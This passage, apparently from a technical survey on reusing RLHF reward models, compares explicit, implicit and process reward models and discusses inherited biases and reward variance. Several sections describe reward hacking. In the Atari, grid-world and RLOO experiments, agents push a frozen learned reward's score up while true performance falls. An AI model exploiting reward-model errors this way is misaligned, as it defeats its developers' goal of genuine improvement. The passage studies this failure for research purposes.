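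One proposal is to replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. With unlimited data, its best prediction for a pair is the true percentage of people who prefer each response, whichever policy wrote the pair. Its proponents acknowledge that with limited data it can still be less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is for real preferences, and the example above is deliberately extreme. Munos and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs "complete relearning" between rounds of training, which seems too strong as a general rule. Malik and colleagues successfully trained a policy with nine reward models, without replacing any of them as the policy changed. If preferences nearly fit the Bradley–Terry model, the scores may hardly need to change.

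### New agents trained on frozen reward models

Games and simulated robots allow a direct test of reuse because researchers can compare a learned reward with the true one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the game score. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments, the annotator was a program with access to the true score instead of a person. The agent and the reward model trained together. In each round, the agent played for a while, the annotator compared clips of its recent play, and the reward model learned from the new labels before the agent continued.

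The researchers then froze the finished reward model from their best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score for the new agent kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces this result. With the original agent, new comparisons could correct a loophole soon after the agent found it. The frozen reward model received no further corrections, so the new agent could keep exploiting its errors.

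McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) investigated what makes such failures more likely in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the "sampler" and the new agent the "relearner". In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated robot earns reward for running forwards and receives a small penalty for effort. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, collected over 50 rounds, whether the sampler trained for 1 million or 8 million steps in total. For each training length, the researchers built ten reward models and trained five relearners on each, which made 50 relearning runs per length.

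The larger budget produced better samplers but worse relearners. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of clips was the cause. A sampler with 8 million steps spent most of its time running well, so its comparisons contained few examples of bad running or of the transition from bad to good. The comparisons from the smaller budget covered a wider range. A relearner starts with random movements, so it needs useful rewards at the early stage that the larger budget's comparisons rarely covered.

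This explanation is a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear in a simple grid world that the researchers also tested. The shift should also be milder for language models, because a new policy normally starts from a competent checkpoint rather than from random behaviour. Still, a developer can't assume that a reward model is reusable just because the policy trained alongside it turned out well.

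A second task shows how the errors arise. The agent moves around a 20 × 20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow doorway into an inside room and an outside room. It earns reward for staying inside. Samplers rarely went outside, so the comparisons barely constrained the rewards there. Some reward models gave parts of the outside room higher rewards than anywhere inside. The sampler's results did not reveal the problem, but a relearner could learn to go to those parts.

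With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, getting close to zero reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' results barely changed. Averaging helps because the five networks make different mistakes where they have no training data. If their errors were independent, averaging would reduce the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, to about 45% of its original size. Reward models built from the same language model may share more of their errors, so the benefit could be smaller.

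### Scoring another language model's responses

For language models, much of the direct evidence comes from comparing two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has a separate output layer for the score, like the ones described so far. An implicit reward model is a by-product of DPO. A policy trained with DPO defines a score for any response through the change in its probability:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

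A developer who has already run DPO can use this score to judge another policy's responses without training anything else.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out comparisons from that dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training dataset, the two kinds were equally accurate on the held-out comparisons, at about 77%. On the other datasets, accuracy fell to 66% for the explicit reward models and 63% for the implicit ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

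The average hides large differences between datasets. The table below gives the accuracy of the explicit reward models built on Gemma-2B.

| Training dataset | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the reward models trained on other data did little better than guessing. But reward models don't always do worse on unfamiliar data. On Chatbot Arena, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback matched the one trained on Arena data. UltraFeedback is about 15 times as large as the Arena dataset and contains responses from many language models, so it may have covered what the Arena test required.

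These datasets also differ in their prompts and judges, so the drops don't isolate the effect of changing the policy. In a narrower test, Lin and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback validation prompts and generated new responses with two Llama 3 8B models, one of which had been through several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 judged the new pairs by the same procedure as in the original dataset. The explicit and implicit reward models were both built on Gemma-2B and trained on the original UltraFeedback responses. The explicit one was again more accurate on the new responses.

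The choice of reward model also affected the policy. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO and then ran two further rounds, in which a reward model picked the best and worst of eight new responses to each prompt. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, was 10.1% after the initial DPO training. The further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

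### Rewording and translation

Two policies can give essentially the same answer in different words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested whether reward models stay accurate when the wording changes. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. Accuracy on these versions mostly measures sensitivity to wording.

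| Test responses | Explicit reward models | Implicit reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit reward models were more accurate than the implicit ones on reworded responses, but still lost almost 9 points. Some of that loss may be legitimate, since GPT-4.1's paraphrasing could remove real differences in clarity between a good response and a bad one. The implicit reward models did better on mathematics and code. When trained on mathematics instead, both kinds scored close to chance on chat and code. Explicit reward models therefore have an advantage mainly when the wording changes.

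A smaller experiment isolated the effect using prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The training data contained four ways of agreeing, always preferred, and four ways of disagreeing, always rejected. Both kinds of reward model learned the training data perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit reward models kept 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far below chance, because they scored the new ways of disagreeing above the new ways of agreeing.

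Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how one training step changes the score of a response outside the training data. If only the output layer learns, the change in an explicit reward model's score for a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ is proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r} \big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the vector that the network computes for a prompt and response, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The new response's score rises if its vector is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. These vectors reflect meaning, so "I agree" can raise the score of "That's right" even though the two have no words in common.

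An implicit reward model can raise a response's score only by making that response's tokens more likely. Tokens compete for probability, so making "agree" more likely can make a synonym less likely in the same position. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and a fixed network, an implicit reward model provably never exceeds 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens missing from its training data. An explicit reward model can succeed on these pairs if the network's vectors separate good responses from bad ones.

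So if the new policy mainly phrases things differently, a developer should generally prefer an explicit reward model to a score taken from an old DPO run. If the new policy works in a different domain, the choice is less clear, and either one may need new data.

### Judging another policy's reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, either to choose among finished solutions or to guide a search while the policy writes. According to *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026), developers typically build the process reward model on a different language model from the policy, freeze it, and use it to score the policy's steps.

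Differences in how policies divide their reasoning into steps can also cause problems. The RLHF Book explains that a process reward model scores responses at markers such as line breaks, so it judges three calculations together if a policy writes them on one line, and separately if a policy puts each on its own line. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), identifies this variety of writing styles as a basic difficulty in defining a step.

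The training labels can also depend on the policy. Human experts can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a policy complete the solution several times from a given step and count how many attempts reach the correct answer. If three of five succeed, the step gets a value of 0.6. A stronger policy might succeed all five times from the same step, so the label partly measures the ability of the policy that completed the solution. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that such labels do not generalise beyond the policy that produced the samples, whereas human labels avoid tying the reward model to one policy.

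*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested several public process reward models on solutions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two of the reward models, both from the RLHFlow project, make a useful comparison because they started from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but differed in the source of their training solutions. One was trained on a Mistral model's solutions, which averaged 237 tokens, and the other on a DeepSeek model's, which averaged 333.

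In one worked example, each reward model was used to guide Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through a search. The reward model trained on Mistral's shorter solutions gave high scores to short responses and led the policy to wrong answers. The one trained on DeepSeek's solutions led it to correct answers but used more tokens. Across the 500 problems of the MATH-500 test, search with either reward model did poorly, sometimes worse than majority voting, which generates many solutions and takes the most common answer without any reward model. The reward models and the policy had the same starting model, but this did not make up for training the reward models on other policies' solutions.

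A reward model's mistakes do more damage in search than in best-of-N sampling. In best-of-N, the policy finishes every solution before the reward model selects one. In search, the reward model selects which partial solutions to continue, so an early mistake can discard every correct path. If it kept a correct path 90% of the time at each of ten steps, a correct path would survive all ten only about 35% of the time. With the RLHFlow reward models, best-of-N usually worked better than search, which is consistent with this explanation.

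In the same experiments, process reward models built on Qwen2.5-Math guided the Llama policy well, although they were trained mostly on solutions from Qwen models. Results improved as the researchers allowed more computation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting model may partly explain this success across families, since a Qwen-based process reward model trained on human step labels had also generalised better than ones based on Mistral or Llama.

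A Qwen-based scorer can still be much less useful for some policies than for others. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) applied a reward model of this kind, Qwen-PRM800K-7B, to mathematics solutions from five policies:

| Policy | Best-of-N with the reward model | Majority voting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.5 | 51.3 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 67.8 | −2.5 |
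| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3 | 60.6 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 46.1 | 51.9 | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 45.0 | 54.1 | −9.1 |

For every policy, choosing the highest-scoring solution was worse than taking a plain vote without the reward model. The loss was smallest for Mistral-7B, a policy from another family, and five times as large for DeepSeek-1.5B. Weighting each solution's vote by its score raised Mistral-7B's result to 52.5, above its plain-vote result, but left DeepSeek-1.5B's at 53.7, slightly below its plain-vote result.

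## What a reward model inherits from its starting model

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can rank new responses differently because they started from different language models. This is the second main reason a reused reward model may not suit a new policy, although it is harder to show that this effect contributed to the PPO failures than to show that it exists.

The starting model supplies the vectors that the output layer turns into scores. When training changes only that layer, a training pair moves a new response's score in proportion to the dot product of the response's vector with $h_c - h_r$, the chosen response's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose $h_c - h_r$ is $(1, -1)$ in two different networks. If the first network represents a new response as $(0.8, 0.3)$, the product is 0.5 and the response's score rises. If the second represents it as $(0.3, 0.8)$, the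 product is −0.5 and the score falls. Both networks learn the training pair correctly, but its effect on the new response depends on the starting model's vectors. Training normally adjusts the whole network, so the vectors change too, but their initial values come from the language model.

### Abilities

The starting model affects accuracy much more in some domains than in others. The table shows some of Malik and colleagues' results for the reward model with the best overall score from each combination of starting model and preference data.

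| Starting model | Factuality, Tulu mix | Factuality, Skywork mix | Factuality, both | Mathematics, Tulu mix | Mathematics, Skywork mix | Mathematics, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 73.3 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 72.6 | 63.2 | 75.2 | 63.4 | 57.9 | 62.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 72.4 | 60.2 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
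| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 74.7 | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |

Factuality depended mainly on the comparisons. Switching from the Tulu mix to the Skywork mix lowered the factuality score by 8.5 to 12.9 points for every starting model, while the five reward models trained on the Skywork mix scored within 3 points of one another. In mathematics, the same five models' scores ranged from 57.9 to 71.6. With both mixes, the Qwen-based reward model beat two reward models ten times its size, built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (69.9) and Tulu 3 70B SFT (67.8). Qwen's chat models are also strong at mathematics, and Malik and colleagues conclude that such abilities carry over to the reward model.

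The mathematics test has only 183 problems, so small differences mean little. On the Tulu mix, Qwen led Llama by one problem, though the lead may have been larger earlier in training. At the same learning rate, the Qwen-based reward model scored 70.5 in mathematics after one epoch on the Tulu mix, 64.5 after two and 61.2 after three, while the one based on Tulu SFT stayed between 60.1 and 62.3. Long training on comparisons may weaken an inherited ability, but there are too few runs to establish that.

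In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters as starting models. They trained each on HelpSteer2, a small preference dataset, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and tested the results on the original RewardBench. They used the Llama 3 model of similar size as the baseline, because about half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. The best alternative in each size group scored 3% to 14% higher than the baseline, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models beat it consistently.

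The search took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues also tried to predict a good starting model from published benchmark results. Several benchmarks correlated with reward-model accuracy at 0.8 or more, but none reliably picked out the few best candidates. Combining four benchmarks with the number of parameters worked better.

### Post-training stages

Post-training also changes what a language model contributes as a starting model. Both research groups tested several descendants of Llama 3.1 8B Base:

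| Starting model | Ahrabian and colleagues, RewardBench | Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The benchmarks differ, so only the order within a column is informative. The pretrained model comes last in both columns, which is good evidence for starting from a model that has had at least supervised fine-tuning. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning made Tulu a worse starting point, and they suggest that these stages slightly degrade other capabilities. But Malik and colleagues found a small improvement from these stages when they trained on both preference mixes.

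The amount of preference data might explain the disagreement. When they trained on either mix alone, Malik and colleagues also got their best Tulu-based average from the SFT checkpoint, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. But they did most of their early tuning on that checkpoint, which could explain a lead of this size. Neither set of results supports a general rule about which post-training stage is best.

Ahrabian and colleagues did not train policies with their reward models, so their results cover only accuracy on fixed responses, which was a poor predictor of success in PPO.

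### Values

Reward models also inherit preferences on matters of taste, where no answer is correct. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examined ten leading open reward models, each built on Llama or on Gemma, Google's open model family. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (individual achievement) and "communion" (relationships with others).

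Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words such as "love" and "friends" lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the reward models were not simply giving high scores to familiar words.

The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups of reward models gave high scores to communion words, but only the Llama-based models had agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Their top ten contained an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the top ten for Gemma-based models contained five communion words and no agency words.

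The researchers found the same pattern in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as an implicit reward, but this ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

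$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. A token with probability 0.1 under Gemma and 0.6 under Llama scores 0.63. For a token with probability one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama, the unweighted logarithm is almost four times as large, but the weighted score is about 0.000003.

"Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question, and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so using a larger starting model would not be an obvious remedy.

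### How much preference data it takes to change them

Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their starting models. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and repeated the word test on each.

When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

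The researchers then varied the amount of data, using 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. More comparisons reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate it. That amount is not always enough. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the other families. Two public reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

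The controlled runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Training all the weights might erase more of the inherited difference. One-word answers are also very different from the paragraphs reward models usually score, though earlier work with longer responses found similar patterns.

These results add a caveat to the advice to copy a successful reward model's recipe onto a new starting model. The new reward model may suit the policy better, but it won't score responses the same way as the original. With a dataset the size of the Skywork mix, some of its preferences will probably still come from the new starting model.

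### Text from the same family

A reward model may also favour text that resembles its starting model's own writing. To test this, Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight sources to 977 prompts and had their reward models rank them. They averaged the inverse of each source's rank, so first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and eighth as 1/8. A source ranked at random would average 0.34.

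Reward models tended to rank text from their starting model's family higher than other reward models did. All of them ranked the same responses, so differences in response quality can't explain this. The tendency also remained when the preference data changed, which suggests that it comes from the starting model.

Familiarity is a plausible mechanism. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites evidence that language models used as judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Models in one family often have similar training data, so they can probably predict one another's text well. A reward model no longer predicts text, but most of its weights come from a language model that did.

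Studies have not found that such judges consistently favour their own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own responses, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found no detectable preference among judges for their own text, but it describes an experiment on four open model families in which judges gave text from related models an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. These judges write verdicts instead of computing a score from an added layer, so the evidence applies only indirectly to ordinary reward models.

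Reward models can overrate a policy from another family too. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared reward-model scores with human votes on Chatbot Arena. It tested five reward models, built on Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on responses from GPT-4o-mini and a version of Gemma 2 9B. All five misjudged how often the Gemma model should win, by between 16% of the largest possible error (the Qwen-based reward model) and 64% (one of the Llama-based ones). Zhu and colleagues point out that the overrated policies had all been through preference optimisation, so they may have learned a style that many reward models score highly.

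### Recognising which model wrote a response

Preference data can teach a reward model to favour particular writers, even though it never sees their names. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with PRISM, a dataset in which people from 38 countries rated responses from 21 language models. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B on 25 overlapping subsets of the data. Each comparison appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five, so the researchers could measure how much seeing it in training helped:

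$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair seen}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair not seen}\big]$$

Here $P(y_c \succ y_r)$ is the probability the reward model assigns to the person's choice. If that probability averages 0.9 for reward models that were trained on the pair and 0.4 for those that were not, the memorisation score is 0.5.

The researchers then fitted a small network to predict these scores from features of the responses, such as length, politeness and the model that wrote them. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which model wrote each response. The reward models had learned that some language models usually win, and they applied this to unseen pairs by recognising each model's style. They did well when the usual winner won, but tended to get a pair wrong when a usually weaker model wrote the better response, unless they had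 memorised that pair.

This shortcut helps when comparing different models but not when training a policy, because all the responses in training come from one model. In PRISM, performance fell when the same model had written both responses, but those pairs came from later turns of a conversation, which may have made them harder for other reasons.

All the reward models in this experiment came from the Llama 3.2 family, so the result is about the comparisons, not the starting model. A developer who builds a reward model from the policy's own checkpoint could still teach it this shortcut by training it on comparisons between many different models.

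### Do these leanings explain the failures in PPO?

A constant preference for one family's style would not be enough to make the transfer fail. Suppose a Llama-based reward model subtracts 0.8 points from every response from the Tulu policy. The gaps between the scores stay the same. In RLOO, four responses that would have scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 now score 1.2, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3, and the best still gets a credit of 1.33. PPO's value model would have to learn the lower level, but after that the updates would be the same. The penalty would also cancel out of the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective, because it multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor.

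A leaning that varies among the policy's own responses could do real damage. Some of the Tulu policy's answers may happen to resemble Llama Instruct's more than others do. Write the reward model's score as

$$\hat r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the response's quality, $s$ is its resemblance to Llama Instruct's writing, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the preference. PPO can then raise the score by imitating Llama Instruct's style without improving the answer. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used, a style bonus of only 0.1 points would multiply a response's relative odds by $e^2$, or 7.4, at the optimum.

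The evidence gives this explanation only limited support. The Llama-based reward models picked good responses from the Tulu policy in best-of-16, so any style preference was too weak to spoil their choices before training. Values inherited from pretraining are an even less likely cause, because the Tulu policy and Llama Instruct share a pretrained model, and reward models built on them should have inherited much the same values. Differences in inherited ability should have led to the opposite result, since the Llama-based reward models were more accurate.

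The own-family test can't settle the question because it compared responses from different sources. A better test would sample many responses to each prompt from the Tulu policy and group those of equal quality. It could measure each response's resemblance to Llama Instruct by how much more probability Llama Instruct assigns to it than the Tulu policy does. If style is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should score the more Llama-like responses higher within each group, and the Tulu-based ones should not. During PPO with a Llama-based reward model, the policy should also drift towards that style while its benchmark results stall. The most convincing evidence would come from subtracting the extra reward for Llama-like style and repeating the run. If the policy then improved as much as it did with the Tulu-based reward models, the inherited preference would account for the failure.

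## Why an accurate reward model can fail to teach a particular policy

A reward model can rank all of a policy's responses correctly and still train that policy very slowly. This happens when it gives almost the same score to every response the policy is likely to write. Researchers call this low reward variance, and it is the third main cause of failure when a developer reuses a reward model. The variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model, so a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's responses may give nearly identical scores to another's.

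### Spread among likely responses

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over one policy's responses to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. The right-hand form is half the average squared gap between their scores, whereas accuracy depends only on which response in each pair scores higher.

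Suppose a reward model gives four responses a, b, c and d the scores 1, 0, 0.50 and 0.49, and people agree with this ranking. One policy splits its probability evenly between a and b, and another splits it evenly between c and d.

| | Policy that writes a and b | Policy that writes c and d |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Reward variance | 0.25 | 0.000025 |
| Initial push towards the better response | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

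The last row comes from the simplest model of a policy, in which each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A gradient step changes a response's logit in proportion to the response's probability multiplied by how far its score is above the average. This product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a and 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 for c, so the second policy starts learning 100 times more slowly, even if people consider c far better than d.

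A KL penalty also limits how far the second policy can shift toward c. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of c over d by $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, at the optimum. The policy will write c about 55% of the time and d about 45%, however long it trains.

### Three theorems about training time

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues study how long a policy takes to improve. They assume that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. They also assume, without real loss of generality, that all rewards lie between −1 and 1.

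Their most general theorem covers any policy that writes one token at a time using a softmax, as language models do. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the average true reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and the average runs over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its weights. In the example, the variance is 10,000 times smaller for the policy that writes c and d, so the minimum training time is about 21 times longer if $C$ is the same. For policies with a separate logit for each response, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound with an exponent of −1/2. That makes the minimum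 100 times longer, in line with the initial push in the table.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks along with the reward variance. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't grow quickly and the policy is slow to leave the flat region. The theorem guarantees that training is slow when variance is low, but not that high variance leads to fast training or better responses.

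Another theorem concerns "tabular" policies, which have a separate logit for each response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it much faster. Razin and colleagues construct the accurate model by ranking every response correctly but keeping the scores close together. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. Accuracy still matters because errors can eventually lead the policy to bad responses.

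The theorem most relevant to transfer also assumes tabular policies, plus a sufficiently weak KL penalty. It shows that different policies can require different reward models. The argument uses two good responses to a prompt, such as a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction. One reward model gives the induction proof +1 and every other response −1, and the other does the same for the contradiction proof.

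Suppose a policy writes the induction proof 20% of the time and the contradiction proof once in 10,000 attempts. For this policy, the reward model that favours induction has a variance of 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the one that favours contradiction has a variance of about 0.0004. If the policy's two probabilities are swapped, the variances swap too. As the rare proof becomes rarer, training time grows without limit with the mismatched reward model but stays bounded with the matched one. This difference doesn't come from one policy being better, because in the formal proof all the policies start with the same average true reward.

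These reward models are deliberately extreme. A real one would give both proofs some credit, and a real language model, unlike a tabular policy, can generalise from one good response to similar ones. The theorem also doesn't involve lineage, so experiments are needed to test whether reward models built for other policies have low variance.

### Training on more or fewer of the policy's own responses

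Razin and colleagues trained five reward models, each starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint of a small policy based on EleutherAI's open model Pythia-2.8B. The share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy ranged from 0% to 100% across the five models, and the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, a public reward model, labelled all the pairs and served as the gold reward model.

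Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so variances can't be compared between reward models that score on different scales. The researchers therefore scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts and rescaled each reward model's 5,000 scores to a standard deviation of 1. A reward variance of 0.630 then means that about 63% of the variation in scores was among responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which doesn't help a policy improve because it can't choose its prompts.

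| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

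Five reward models started from the same model and differed only in their training data. The one trained on none of the policy's own responses gave scores with half the variance of the one trained only on them. It was also less accurate on the policy's responses, although it was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback. Distribution shift can therefore slow training by narrowing the spread of scores as well as by making them wrong.

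After one epoch of RLOO training, the policy's gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

The flattened scorer ranks every response exactly as the gold reward model does, but the researchers multiplied its scores by 0.001 for half of the training prompts. It improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, some learned reward models improved the policy faster than even the unmodified gold reward model. In longer runs, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from the gold reward model and could reverse as the policy exploited their errors.

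The correlation of 0.83 overstates how well variance predicts real improvement. It comes from only a handful of reward models, and it fell to between 0.26 and 0.41 when Razin and colleagues used a smaller policy and also changed either its fine-tuning data or the gold reward model. Variance predicted the gain in the reward model's own score more reliably, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98. This fits the theory, since a policy can quickly learn to raise a score that is wrong.

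One of these repeats suggests that a developer can increase the variance by changing the policy. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B on the preferred UltraFeedback responses instead of a separate set of demonstrations, the variance of the reward model without on-policy pairs rose from 0.374 to 0.746. Its accuracy on the policy's responses hardly changed, going from 55.3% to 56.7%. However, the reward model started from the policy's checkpoint in both cases, so changing the policy also changed the reward model's starting point.

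### Public reward models on six policies

Razin and colleagues also reused four public reward models unchanged, which is closer to what a developer who downloads a reward model would do. They trained six policies with each reward model for two epochs. The table shows the gain in gold reward, averaged over three runs, with the best result for each policy in bold.

| Policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
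|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.108 | **0.176** |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.131 | **0.167** | 0.094 | 0.140 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | **0.320** | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.280 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.097 | **0.124** | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | **0.272** | 0.243 | 0.248 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.091 | **0.099** | 0.094 | 0.096 |

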